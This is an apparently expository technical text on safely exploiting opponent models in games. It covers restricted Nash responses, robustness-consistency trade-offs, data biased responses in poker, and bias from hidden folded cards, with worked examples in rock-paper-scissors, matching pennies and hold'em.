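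For the hold'em responses of 2007, the formula gives only rough figures. The response to A60 won 582 millibets a hand. At the target exploitability of 100, it breaks even if A60's model describes the opponent in 15 per cent of hands. The response to PsOpti4, which won 85, needs 54 per cent. But exploitability is likely to be higher in the full game. At 300, about the figure for Hyperborean 2007, the percentages rise to 34 and 78.

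The guarantee covers every opponent in C(p), but the agent can also profit from opponents outside it. A player who plays rock 60 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and never scissors is outside the set for every p above 0, because the model gives scissors a positive probability. The strategy (1/3, 2/3, 0) still earns 0.267 a round from this player, more than the 0.167 the model predicts.

### What p is often mistaken for

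The model doesn't have to be exactly right for p to be high, so p is not the probability that it is. A model made of estimated frequencies is almost never exactly right. For example, a player whose true probabilities are 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 differs from the model in every move, but C(p) includes this player for any p up to 0.96.

Knowing the probability that the model is right also doesn't settle the value of p. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that it faces A60 and knows that the only alternatives are the other programs in the 2007 cross-table. It can calculate its expected payoff against each program and weight each payoff by the probability of facing that program. If it set p to 0.9 instead, it would treat the other programs as worst-case opponents, which they were not.

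Even when the alternative really is a perfect enemy, the effect on the agent depends on how the 10 per cent arises. An opponent who departs from the model in one round out of ten reduces the agent's payoff a little throughout the match. A one-in-ten chance of meeting an enemy who never follows the model reduces the expected payoff by the same amount, but an agent that meets this enemy loses on average in every round until it changes strategy.

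People also confuse p with the share of rounds in which to play the best response. At p = 0.75, the restricted Nash response in rock-paper-scissors is (1/3, 2/3, 0) in every round. An agent that instead played paper in three quarters of rounds and the default in the rest would gain 0.188 a round against the model and have an exploitability of 0.75. Against an opponent who follows the model three quarters of the time and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most, this agent loses 0.047 a round, while the restricted Nash response earns 0.042. Playing paper less often would reduce the loss but could not make the average payoff positive, because mixing in the default shrinks the gain and the exploitability in the same proportion. The opponent would still have to follow the model more than 80% of the time for that to happen.

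### Is it too cautious to assume a perfect enemy?

In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) call it "excessively conservative" to assume that an opponent who departs from the model plays the most damaging strategy possible. They argue that an agent fairly confident in its model should consider how its payoff changes when the opponent's strategy differs slightly from the prediction.

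Let M be the largest payoff in absolute value and N the number of options the opponent has. If the model's probability for every option is off by less than ε/(M × N), the agent's payoff differs from the predicted payoff by less than ε, even if the agent plays a full best response to the model. In rock-paper-scissors, M is 1 and N is 3. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the payoff from always playing paper must be within 0.15 of the predicted 0.25, so it is at least 0.10. The actual worst case is slightly better, a payoff of 0.15.

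The bound is much weaker in games with several moves. The proof adds up errors over the opponent's complete plans, which specify an action at every information set. An opponent with 20 information sets and two actions at each has about a million plans, so the permitted error in each is tiny. Ganzfried and Sun also note that a model can be wrong because the opponent improves, adapts or deliberately misleads, and there is no limit on how much the opponent's play can change in these ways.

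The restricted Nash response is also less extreme than the objection suggests, at least in one-move games, because C(p) is itself a neighbourhood of the model. At p = 0.95, the perfect enemy controls only 5 per cent of the opponent's play. The rock-paper-scissors opponent can therefore play rock between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors between 23.75 and 28.75 per cent each, so no probability differs from the model's by more than 3.75 percentage points. Ganzfried and Sun mention 0.95 and 0.99 as typical choices of p.

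Their objection has more force in poker. Suppose the model makes a certain bet in 1 per cent of hands. At p = 0.95, the free opponent could make that bet in every hand it controls. When the agent sees the bet, the probability that it faces the enemy could then be

0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.84.

The agent therefore has to respond to the bet mostly as if it faced a perfect opponent, even if it has seen the actual opponent make that bet thousands of times and has learned which cards they usually hold when they do. A single p for the whole hand cannot reflect this knowledge, which is one reason to set confidence separately at each decision point.

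### Staying close to the observed frequencies

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) replaces the assumption of a perfect opponent with a set of possible opponent strategies that depends on the amount of data. The agent counts the opponent's moves, considers every strategy that fits the counts well enough, and plays the maxmin strategy against that set.

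They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a candidate strategy matches the observed frequencies and grows as it departs from them:

KL = sum over moves of observed frequency × ln(observed frequency / candidate's probability).

After N observations of an opponent with k possible moves, the set includes every candidate whose divergence is at most

[(k − 1) × ln(N + 1) + ln(1/δ)]/N.

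If the opponent's strategy has not changed, this set contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. When the set contains that strategy, the agent earns at least the game value on average, because its worst-case payoff over a subset of the opponent's strategies cannot be lower than its worst-case payoff over all of them.

The agent needs a fair amount of data before it can exploit a mild habit. In rock-paper-scissors, it cannot guarantee a profit while the set includes an opponent who plays every move equally often. If the observed frequencies are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and δ is 0.05, the set excludes that opponent only after about 240 rounds.

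As the data accumulate, the set shrinks towards the true strategy and the agent's play approaches the best response. Wang and colleagues proved that, against an unchanging opponent, the total shortfall from the best response over T rounds grows no faster than √(T × ln T), so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. A restricted Nash response with a fixed p lacks this guarantee. If p were below 2/3, the agent would never exploit this opponent, however long they played.

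Wang and colleagues tested the method with a table-tennis robot that had to choose a forehand, backhand or middle pose before each serve. From 600 recorded serves, they estimated how often each pose would lead to a successful return. The robot's maxmin strategy was to choose forehand 21 per cent of the time and middle 79 per cent, which guarantees a success rate of about 46 per cent. If every serve went to the right, always choosing forehand would succeed 65 per cent of the time.

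Three volunteers each served more than 100 balls, and planning software judged from each ball's path which poses would have returned it. One volunteer served about equally to all three regions, and the robot soon learned to choose the middle pose. Another preferred the right, and the robot gradually moved towards always choosing forehand. The third deliberately changed preference after about 85 serves. The robot's results worsened until a statistical test detected the change at around serve 100. The robot then discarded its old data and returned to the maxmin strategy. Over the whole session, it did better than any fixed pose and better than a version without the test.

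The guarantee does not cover the third volunteer's change. The 1 − δ refers to the strategy that produced the data, which the opponent may no longer be playing. The set keeps shrinking as the number of observations grows, even if those observations are no longer relevant. Ellsberg similarly considered sample size an unreliable guide to confidence when the relevance of the evidence is in doubt.

If a rock-paper-scissors opponent has only ever played rock, the neighbourhood has the same form as C(p), so we can calculate the p it implies. With δ = 1/(N + 1), a setting that Wang and colleagues' regret bound allows, p is 0.49 after 10 rounds of rock, 0.87 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000. The agent starts playing pure paper after 24 rounds. If the opponent then switches to scissors, the agent loses one unit per round until its strategy adjusts. With a fixed p of 0.6, the agent would have stayed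 at (1/3, 2/3, 0) and lost a third of a unit per round after the switch, no matter how long the opponent had played rock.

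## How much must an agent give up to be protected?

Every method so far gives up some gain when the opponent model is right to reduce the loss when it is wrong, and some methods give up less than others for the same protection. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, proved that in some games no method can keep nearly all of the gain at almost no risk, and worked out how much gain an agent must give up for protection in those games.

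### Missed opportunity and risk

Li and colleagues study rules, where a rule specifies what the agent plays for every model it might have learned. They compare the rule's expected payoff with the highest expected payoff available against the opponent's true strategy:

shortfall = [best payoff against the true strategy] − [the rule's payoff against the true strategy].

The rule's missed opportunity is its largest shortfall when the model is right. Its risk is its largest shortfall over all combinations of model and true strategy, however wrong the model is. Lower is better for both.

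Risk measures how much less an agent earns than it could have if it had known the opponent's strategy, whereas exploitability measures loss relative to the game value. In the 2007 hold'em experiments, CFR5 beat A60 but earned 2,077 millibets a hand less than it could have.

Exploitability and risk can even favour opposite strategies. Suppose that the agent in a zero-sum game can stay out, which always pays 0, or enter, which loses 1 against the opponent's first move and wins 10 against its second. Staying out is the worst-case default. It has an exploitability of 0 but a risk of 10, because the agent misses out on winning 10 if the opponent makes the second move. Always entering has an exploitability and a risk of 1.

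### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The agent wins one unit if the choices match and loses one if they differ. If the agent plays heads with probability x and the opponent with probability y*, the agent's expected payoff is

(2x − 1)(2y* − 1).

The default is x = 1/2, which earns the game value of zero against any opponent. The best response is to play the opponent's more likely side every time, which earns |2y* − 1|.

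Suppose the agent uses the coin-flip method and plays the best response to its model with probability λ. There are two cases:

- If the model is right about which side the opponent favours, the agent earns λ|2y* − 1| and falls short by (1 − λ)|2y* − 1|.
- If the model has the wrong side, the agent loses λ|2y* − 1| and falls short by (1 + λ)|2y* − 1|.

Both shortfalls are largest when the opponent always plays the same side, which makes |2y* − 1| equal to 1. The rule's missed opportunity is therefore 1 − λ, and its risk is 1 + λ.

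To show that no other rule does better, take any rule that misses at most 1 − λ. Suppose its model predicts that the opponent always plays tails, and let x be the probability that the rule then plays heads. If the model is right, the agent earns 1 − 2x when it could have earned 1, a shortfall of 2x. Since the rule misses at most 1 − λ,

2x ≤ 1 − λ.

Now suppose that the opponent really always plays heads. The agent earns 2x − 1 when it could again have earned 1, so its shortfall is

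2 − 2x ≥ 2 − (1 − λ) = 1 + λ.

The argument applies to every method of choosing x. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for any x, so the agent can only move the loss from one case to the other.

| λ | Missed opportunity | Risk | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 (best response) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Even the default has a risk of 1, because it wins nothing from an opponent who always plays heads. No rule has a lower risk, so protection can at most halve the risk of a best response.

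These figures allow for a model that is completely wrong. Smaller errors reduce the agent's payoff much less in this game. If the model's probability of heads is off by at most e, it can predict the wrong side only when the opponent's true probability is within e of one half. When e is small, the agent has little to win or lose against such an opponent. For e up to 1/2, the largest shortfall is the greater of 1 − λ and 2e(1 + λ). At λ = 0.8, the shortfall can reach 0.2 even with a perfect model, and errors of up to 0.05 don't raise that limit. The limit rises to 0.9 for errors of up to 0.25, and to 1.8 for errors of up to 0.5.

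### The general theorems

Li and colleagues extend both halves of the argument to other one-move games. The agent's hypothesis set contains every opponent strategy it considers possible and must include the true one. Four quantities describe the game and this set.

| Quantity | Meaning | Matching pennies, all strategies possible |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The largest expected payoff, ignoring its sign, that any agent strategy can have against a strategy in the set | 1 |
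| ν | The best-response payoff against the strategy in the set that is hardest to exploit | 0 |
| η | The distance between the two most different strategies in the set, adding up the differences in probability over all moves | 2 |
| κ | The "type intensity", a measure of how far two strategies in the set favour different moves | 1 |

The calculation of κ uses pairs of strategies from the set, y and z, where y puts more than half its probability on moves that it plays more often than z does. For each pair, the result is z's total probability on all the other moves minus its total probability on the moves that y favours. κ is the largest result. It equals 1 if, in some pair, z never plays the moves that y favours, as when one strategy always plays heads and the other always plays tails.

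The first theorem (3.1) is about what the agent can achieve. It applies to any payoff matrix, including those of games that are not zero-sum. For every λ from 0 to 1, the coin-flip rule has

missed opportunity ≤ (1 − λ)(μ − ν)

risk ≤ (1 − λ)(μ − ν) + λμη.

The rule mixes the best response with a safe strategy, the maxmin strategy against the hypothesis set. If the set includes every mixture of its members, the safe strategy guarantees ν. No strategy can earn more than μ, so the safe part of the mixture falls short by at most μ − ν. The best-response part falls short only when the model is wrong, and the λμη term covers that shortfall.

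That term can be too small if the hypothesis set is narrow. Suppose the agent knows that its opponent in matching pennies plays heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Then μ is 0.2, ν is 0 and η is 0.4, so the formula gives a risk of 0.08 at λ = 1. But if the model predicts 60 per cent heads and the opponent actually plays 40 per cent, an agent that always plays heads loses 0.2 a round when it could have won 0.2, a shortfall of 0.4. This problem does not arise when the set contains every mixed strategy, because η is then 2 and no shortfall can exceed 2μ.

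The second theorem (3.2) is an impossibility result. For any hypothesis set with κ of at least 0, there is a payoff matrix within the limits μ and ν for which every rule that misses at most (1 − λ)(μ − ν) has a risk of at least

(1 + λ)(κμ − ν).

The bounds from the two theorems match in a special case, Corollary 3.1. Suppose the game is fair (ν = 0), its payoffs lie between −α and α, and the opponent may use any mixed strategy. The coin-flip rule then misses at most (1 − λ)α and has a risk of at most (1 + λ)α. For some payoff matrix of this size, no rule that misses at most (1 − λ)α has a lower risk.

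When the game is not fair, the upper and lower limits on risk differ by 2λν, even if η is 2 and κ is 1. Li and colleagues tested this by adding 0.2 to every payoff in matching pennies, which makes μ 1.2 and ν 0.2. At λ = 1, the upper limit is 2.4 and the lower limit is 2. In simulations of 100 and 1,000 runs against six types of opponent, the results matched the lower limit. This is expected because adding the same amount to every payoff raises the agent's payoff and the best available payoff equally, so every shortfall stays the same.

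### Why the trade-off bends in other games

The impossibility half of the corollary is about the least favourable payoff matrix, and hold'em is a different game. The coin flip can therefore be optimal under the corollary even though Johanson and colleagues found that restricted Nash responses earned more in poker at the same exploitability. They described the trade-off curves for these responses as highly concave.

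The matrix in the proof is matching pennies with duplicate moves. The agent's first move wins against one group of opponent moves and loses to the rest. The agent's other moves all do the reverse, so only the probability of the first move matters.

With a single probability to choose, the trade-off has to be straight. Suppose the model in matching pennies predicts heads with probability y, where y is more than 1/2. For any x from 1/2 to 1, the agent's exploitability is 2x − 1 and its gain against the model is (2y − 1)(2x − 1), so

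gain = (2y − 1) × exploitability.

Every strategy between the default and the best response mixes the two, and the ε-safe best response is the mixture that plays the best response with probability λ = ε. A restricted Nash response does no better. It is the default when p is below 1/(2y) and the full best response when p is above it. With y = 0.75, its exploitability jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 2/3.

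The curve bends in rock-paper-scissors because a third move gives the agent more options, and it also bends when the loss is measured in hindsight. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent always plays rock. At λ = 2/3, the coin flip plays paper 7/9 of the time and the other moves 1/9 each. It misses 1/3 and has a risk of 5/3. Playing paper 2/3 of the time and rock 1/3 also misses 1/3, but its risk is 4/3. If the agent uses this strategy whenever paper is the best response, and the equivalent strategies for rock and scissors, it never misses more than 1/3 under any correct model. Li and colleagues describe the coin flip as optimal for a fair game when every mixed strategy is possible. Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions, but the coin flip is not optimal there, so their claim is true of the worst fair game but not of every fair game.

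In some games an agent gives up nothing to be protected. Li and colleagues also simulated several games with two moves per player, and in one of them the agent had a move that was best whatever the opponent did. An agent that always makes such a move has no missed opportunity and no risk. The theorems give only the worst possible trade-off, so a designer needs to compute the actual trade-off for each game.

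### Consistency and robustness

Li and colleagues took the idea of this trade-off from research on algorithms with predictions, in which a program must act before it knows the future but has a forecast that may be wrong. In the ski-rental problem, for example, a skier must decide each day whether to keep renting or to buy, without knowing how many days of skiing are left. The usual measure is the competitive ratio, the program's cost divided by the lowest cost possible in hindsight. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) defines an algorithm as α-consistent if this ratio approaches α as the prediction error goes to zero, and as β-robust if the ratio never exceeds β however bad the prediction is. Consistency corresponds to missed opportunity and robustness to risk, but consistency and robustness are ratios of costs, while missed opportunity and risk are differences in payoff. In *Optimal Robustness-Consistency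 Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, Wei and Zhang (2020) trace this line of work to two papers from 2018 and prove the first non-trivial limits on the trade-off, for ski rental and a scheduling problem.

Both measures take the worst case over predictions and futures, so an algorithm can be optimal by these measures and still do worse than it needs to with a particular prediction. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, showed that this happens with existing algorithms for ski rental and for one-max search, in which a seller has to accept or reject each price as it arrives. Their method sets a limit on robustness and finds the best consistency for the prediction received. It then finds the best robustness available at that consistency. The ε-safe best response is similarly tailored to the agent's model. The gains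 depend on the problem. For scheduling two jobs, Li, Christianson and Li found that an existing algorithm was already optimal for every prediction.

Optimal algorithms can also be brittle, meaning that a small prediction error can leave only the robustness guarantee in force. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes a result that, in some problems, every algorithm with an optimal trade-off between consistency and robustness is brittle. The coin flip in matching pennies is not, because its shortfall grows gradually with the model's error.

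### When actions affect what happens next

In many settings, the players' actions change the situation they will face later. Li and colleagues model this as a stochastic Bayesian game. Each state determines the payoffs for the actions players can take, and the next state depends on chance and on what the players did. Each opponent has an unknown type, which fixes its strategy in every state. The agent discounts future payoffs by a factor γ per step, so at γ = 0.9 a payoff one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value.

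The proof for the coin flip does not carry over, because a different action now can lead to different states later. Li and colleagues use another rule instead. In each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

λ × [payoff now and later if the opponents follow the model] + (1 − λ) × [payoff now and later if they play their worst-case strategies].

Let r be the largest payoff in a single step, ignoring its sign, and let ν now be the total discounted payoff that the agent can guarantee. Theorem 4.1 gives these limits for the rule:

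missed opportunity ≤ (1 − λ)(C₁r − γν)/(1 − λγ)

risk ≤ (1 + λ)(C₂r − γν)/(1 − λγ),

where C₁ = (γ² − 3γ + 6)/(1 − γ)² and C₂ = (3 − 2γ²)/(1 − γ)². By Theorem 4.2, there is a game in which every strategy that misses at most (1 − λ)(r − ν)/(1 − λγ) has a risk of at least (1 + λ)(r − ν)/(1 − λγ). The proof uses a game with only one state, where the problem reduces to the one-move case.

Li and colleagues conclude that the rule is optimal up to constant factors, but those factors are large. At γ = 0.9 and ν = 0, C₁ is 411 and C₂ is 138. The agent's total discounted payoff must lie between −10r and 10r, so no strategy can fall short by more than 20r, yet the limit on risk is at least 138r. Substituting the constants for other values of γ and λ shows that this limit is always higher than the largest possible shortfall, so it guarantees nothing. The limit on missed opportunity is more useful, but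 at γ = 0.9 it guarantees something only when λ is above about 0.995.

The rule can also leave the agent with no protection. In matching pennies repeated in a single state, a worst-case opponent plays heads half the time, so the agent earns zero whichever side it chooses. The second term of the rule is therefore the same for both actions, and the model determines the choice for any λ above zero. The agent plays the full best response, which has an exploitability of 1. A restricted Nash response avoids this problem because the free opponent in its calculation can adjust to the agent's strategy.

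### Protecting elephants from poachers

Li and colleagues applied the framework to a simulated ranger who guards elephants against a poacher. They used location records for 32 African elephants in Hwange National Park, Zimbabwe, from 2009 to 2017. They divided each year into a rainy season (October to March) and a dry season (April to September), which produced 16 states. They also divided the area into a three-by-three grid and assigned each elephant to a square based on its average location that season. Some seasons had no recorded elephants in the area.

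The ranger and the poacher each choose one of the nine squares. If they choose the same square, the ranger gains the number of elephants in it and the poacher loses 2. If they choose different squares, the poacher gains the number of elephants in its square and the ranger loses the same number. The game then moves at random from a rainy season to a dry one or the reverse, and is slightly more likely to move between seasons that were next to each other in the data.

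Suppose the busiest square holds 12 elephants and the next busiest holds 8. A ranger whose model predicts that the poacher will go to the busiest square guards it, and earns 12 if the prediction is right. If the poacher goes to the other square, the ranger loses 8 but could have earned 8 by guarding that square, a shortfall of 16.

The simulation included six types of poacher. One always went to the busiest square, one to the second busiest, one played a minimax strategy and one chose at random. A fifth switched to its minimax strategy if the ranger had guarded the busiest square more than half the time. The sixth was a small neural network whose inputs were the current state and both players' last four actions. Li and colleagues produced it by evolving populations of networks for both roles, keeping those that earned the most.

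The simulation compares the ranger's average payoff against each type at different values of λ, and the results are presented as evidence that the trade-off matters in practice. It is a limited test of the theory for stochastic games, though, because neither player's actions affect which season comes next. It also leaves out the poacher who would do the most damage to the ranger's chosen strategy, so its averages do not measure the worst case.

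The worst case may be the wrong one to prepare for here. A captured poacher loses 2 regardless of how many elephants are in the square, but the ranger's payoff depends on their number. A self-interested poacher may therefore risk entering a crowded square that an attacker trying only to hurt the ranger would avoid.

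## What if the model rests on few or biased observations?

A learned model is rarely equally accurate in every situation. An agent may have seen an opponent's first bet a hundred thousand times and its reply to a late raise only twice. A restricted Nash response applies one confidence weight to the whole model, regardless of how many observations support each part. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed how poorly this can perform in heads-up limit hold'em and proposed a remedy.

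### Overfitting to the model

The opponent was a near copy of Orange, an aggressive program from the first man-machine poker championship. Orange plays an equilibrium of an altered game in which the winner of a hand receives 7 per cent extra. Playing this way is a mild weakness in ordinary poker. Even a perfect response within the abstract game wins only 28 millibets a hand against it.

Johanson and Bowling used the 2007 method to build their model from a million games between Orange and Probe, a program that calls and raises at random. Where they had no data, they again set the model to call. They then computed restricted Nash responses for nine values of p between 0 and 1.

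As p rose, the responses won more from the model but began to do markedly worse against Orange itself, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays each move a third of the time, and in 12 rounds the agent happens to count five rocks, four papers and three scissors. The model predicts that paper will earn (5 − 3)/12, or 1/6 of a unit per round, but paper actually earns zero on average. The agent chose paper because luck made it look good, so its prediction was bound to be too high. A poker agent chooses this way at a huge number of information sets.

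When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable, and the response could earn less than the equilibrium strategy.

The source of the data mattered too. Johanson and Bowling built another model from a million games that Orange played against itself, and the resulting responses were useless. Self-play shows the situations that Orange reaches most often, but it leaves out large parts of the game that Orange avoids, and the model defaulted to calling in those parts. The best reply to someone who always calls is to bet every good hand and never bluff, which is poor play against an opponent who does fold. Probe had avoided this problem by leading Orange into every situation that Orange's own choices allowed.

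### A separate confidence for each information set

Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data biased response, replaces the single p with a weight p(I) for each of the opponent's information sets I. The agent computes it as follows:

1. It counts n, the number of times it has seen the opponent act at I, and how often the opponent chose each action.
2. It converts n into a confidence p(I), which is zero when n is zero.
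3. It sets up an altered game in which the opponent, on reaching I, must follow the model with probability p(I) and may otherwise do as it likes.
4. It solves the altered game and plays its own part of the equilibrium.

In the altered game, the opponent's probability of taking action a at I is

p(I) × [model's probability of a] + (1 − p(I)) × [opponent's free choice].

The model no longer needs invented calls. Where the agent has no data, the calculation allows the opponent any strategy, so the agent prepares for the worst case.

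Johanson and Bowling tried four ways of turning counts into confidence. Each has a ceiling, p_max, which the designer varies to trade gain against exploitability. With p_max at 1, the functions give these weights:

| Observations at I | 1-Step | 10-Step | 0–10 Linear | 1-Curve, n/(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
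| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The 1-Step responses still overfitted, although they did not use the invented calls. Frequencies based on only a few observations were therefore a serious problem by themselves. Responses using the other three functions did not overfit, even with p_max at 1.

Johanson and Bowling used the linear function for their remaining tests. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the responses gained very little, but they became only marginally more exploitable as long as p_max was below 1. Self-play data now produced useful responses, though data from Probe still produced better ones. All these results come from one opponent that was close to equilibrium.

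Local weights also help with the earlier example of a bet that the model makes in only 1 per cent of hands. With a single p of 0.95, an agent that saw the bet had to assume an 84 per cent chance that it faced the free opponent. If the agent has observed the opponent at that information set 10,000 times, the 1-Curve function with p_max at 1 gives the free opponent only 0.01 per cent of the play there, and the chance of facing it after a bet falls to about 1 per cent. With p_max at 0.95, that chance would still be about 84 per cent.

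The opponent's freedom now depends on a separate draw at each decision, so the ceiling p_max means something different from p. If the weight is 0.75 everywhere and the opponent acts four times in a hand, it is free throughout the hand only 0.25⁴ of the time, or 0.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the restricted Nash calculation.

### What the data biased response gives up

Every restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response. Johanson and Bowling do not claim this for the data biased response, and a small example shows that a data biased response may not be an ε-safe best response.

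Suppose a coin toss sends both players to one of two rock-paper-scissors tables. At each table, the model predicts that the opponent will play rock half the time, paper a quarter and scissors a quarter. The agent has plenty of data from table A, where its confidence is 0.95, and none from table B, where its confidence is 0. Its data biased response is to play paper at A and the default at B. The alternative below plays rock one third of the time and paper two thirds at both tables.

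| Strategy | Gain if the model is right at both tables | Exploitability | Gain if the model is right at A but the opponent always plays scissors at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data biased response | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) at both tables | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/12 |

The alternative earns more against the model and is less exploitable, so the data biased response is not an ε-safe best response. But the alternative's advantage depends on a prediction for table B that no data supports. If that prediction is badly wrong, the alternative loses and the data biased response keeps its gain.

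Even if the model rests on few or biased observations, the data biased response still has a weaker guarantee. It is a maxmin strategy against all opponents who, at each information set, take each action at least p(I) times as often as the model predicts, so it earns at least the game value on average against any of them. An agent that also needs a fixed minimum payoff against every opponent has to calculate the finished strategy's exploitability and lower p_max if that exploitability is too high.

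Johanson and Bowling also gave the curve function a Bayesian justification. A Dirichlet prior, a common starting belief about a set of probabilities, works like adding imaginary observations to the real ones. With s imaginary observations and n real ones, the real ones get a weight of n/(s + n) in the estimate. When p(I) equals this weight, the data biased response maximizes the worst-case expected payoff over all priors worth at most s imaginary observations at each information set.

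This protects the agent against a badly chosen prior, but not against a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose an opponent has bet in 5 of 10 observations. With s = 1, the agent allows for betting frequencies between 45 and 55 per cent. The standard error of an estimate from 10 observations is about 16 percentage points, so the true frequency will often lie outside that range. Wang and colleagues used a set that contains the whole true strategy with a stated probability, but it makes the agent much more cautious while data are scarce.

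### When folded cards stay hidden

In the 2009 experiments, every observation showed both players' cards, even when the game ended in a fold. Real opponents do not show the cards they fold. Guo (2026) examined what happens to a model built only from hands that reach a showdown in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*.

In Guo's example, the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. When the agent bets, the opponent either folds, which hides the hand, or calls, which reveals it. Guo gives no fold rates, so suppose they are 10 per cent for strong hands and 70 per cent for weak ones. A thousand bets would then produce, on average:

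| Opponent's hand | Dealt | Folds (hidden) | Calls (revealed) | True fold rate | Fold rate among revealed hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 0% |
| Weak | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% | 0% |

If an opponent folds 70 per cent of weak hands but folded hands are never revealed, an agent that computes frequencies from revealed hands will conclude that the opponent never folds. More data make the agent more confident in this error. After 150 revealed weak hands, all of them calls, a standard 95 per cent interval puts the fold rate for weak hands below 2 per cent. After 1,500, the interval puts it below 0.2 per cent.

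The error is not limited to folds. As the data accumulate, the estimated frequency of an action approaches

true frequency × [chance of a showdown after that action] / [chance of a showdown overall].

An action's frequency among revealed hands equals its true frequency only if every action the opponent uses is equally likely to lead to a showdown. Suppose an opponent folds 50 per cent of the time, calls 30 per cent and raises 20 per cent, and that calls always lead to a showdown but raises do only half the time. Among the revealed hands, 75 per cent will be calls and 25 per cent raises, so calls will appear three times as common as raises when they are really one and a half times as common.

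The agent also sees that the opponent folds 400 times in 1,000, but it cannot infer from this count which hands the opponent folds. Another opponent could produce the same total by folding 70 per cent of strong hands and 10 per cent of weak ones. Guo calls such opponents public twins.

The original opponent and its twin can require opposite play. Suppose the pot holds 2 chips, the bet is 1 chip, and the agent has a middling hand that beats weak hands and loses to strong ones. If checking leads straight to a showdown, betting rather than checking changes the agent's expected payoff by (3s − w)/2 chips, where s and w are the rates at which the opponent folds strong and weak hands. Betting lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.2 chips against the original opponent and raises it by 1 chip against the twin.

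Guo measured the bias using a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of hold'em. The intervals built from revealed hands all contained the true values up to 10,000 hands, but at a million hands, between 69 and 74 per cent did.

Local confidence weights reduce the damage but cannot eliminate it, because they depend on sample size, and a biased sample can be as large as an unbiased one. Guo tested versions of both responses in the simplified game with 100,000 hands of data and the same safety budget of 0.5 chips. A comparison agent ignored revealed cards and used only the public frequencies of folds, calls and raises. It played the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff against any opponent consistent with those frequencies. The entries are average gains in chips per hand.

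| Opponent | Public frequencies only | Restricted Nash response | Data biased response | Best possible within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0.000 | −0.055 | −0.004 | 0.00 |
| Folds too often in the last round | 0.645 | 0.142 | 0.488 | 0.83 |
| Folds too often in the round before | 0.069 | −0.004 | 0.027 | 0.73 |
| Calls too often with strong hands | 0.304 | 0.608 | 0.346 | 1.43 |

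When the opponent's weakness was in its folding, the agent did better by ignoring the revealed cards than by fitting a model to them. The restricted Nash response did best when the weakness was in the opponent's calls, which the agent could see. But in a more detailed version of the game, the data biased response beat the public-frequency agent against two of the three weak opponents.

### When does a model approach the truth?

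*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* calls a method consistent if its model approaches an opponent's fixed strategy as the number of games grows. The estimator based on revealed hands is not consistent, and neither are Bayesian methods that compare a small set of candidate strategies sampled before play begins.

Such a method predicts a weighted average of its candidates. If none of them plays rock more than half the time, the prediction can never exceed one half, even against an opponent who plays rock 80 per cent of the time. The method can fail even when an average of the candidates would be exactly right. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and the candidates are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their equal average is the true strategy. But the weights depend on how well each candidate explains the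 data alone. For one rock, one paper and one scissors, the candidates give probabilities of

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.030.

These small differences compound, so after 300 rounds with equal numbers of each move, starting from equal weights, the candidate (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) has more than 99 per cent of the weight. An agent that plays the best response will then always choose scissors, which gains nothing against this opponent and has an exploitability of 1.

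The paper's own method searches all strategies instead of a sample. When the opponent folds, the method adds up the probabilities of every hand the opponent could have held, so folds count as evidence too. It then finds the strategy that best fits both the prior and the observations. This is a concave maximisation problem, so a gradual uphill search cannot get stuck at a strategy that is only locally best.

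In Kuhn poker, the method played 3,000 hands against each of 100 random opponents. By the end, the best response to its model earned an average of 0.573 a hand, compared with 0.576 for a best response to the opponents' true strategies. Three methods that each used ten sampled candidates earned between 0.537 and 0.557. The most profitable equilibrium strategy for each opponent earned 0.173.

The proof of consistency assumes that the prior includes the opponent's real strategy, that any two different strategies produce different patterns in what the agent can observe, and that the agent keeps returning to every information set whose probabilities it is learning. The experiment drew its Kuhn opponents from the same prior that the method used, so it did not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

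An exploiting agent can easily break the condition about returning. Vexbot did this when it folded so often that it didn't see the cards that would have corrected its model. Such an agent has to make some bets to gain information.

### Finding the folds by subtraction

The agent can work out the hidden fold rates in the two-hand example if it counts correctly. About 500 of the 1,000 hands were strong, because the deal determines that. The agent saw 450 strong hands call, so about 50 folded, which is 10 per cent. It saw 150 weak hands call, so about 350 folded, which is 70 per cent. The general rule is

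hands that folded = hands that reached the decision − hands that took any other action.

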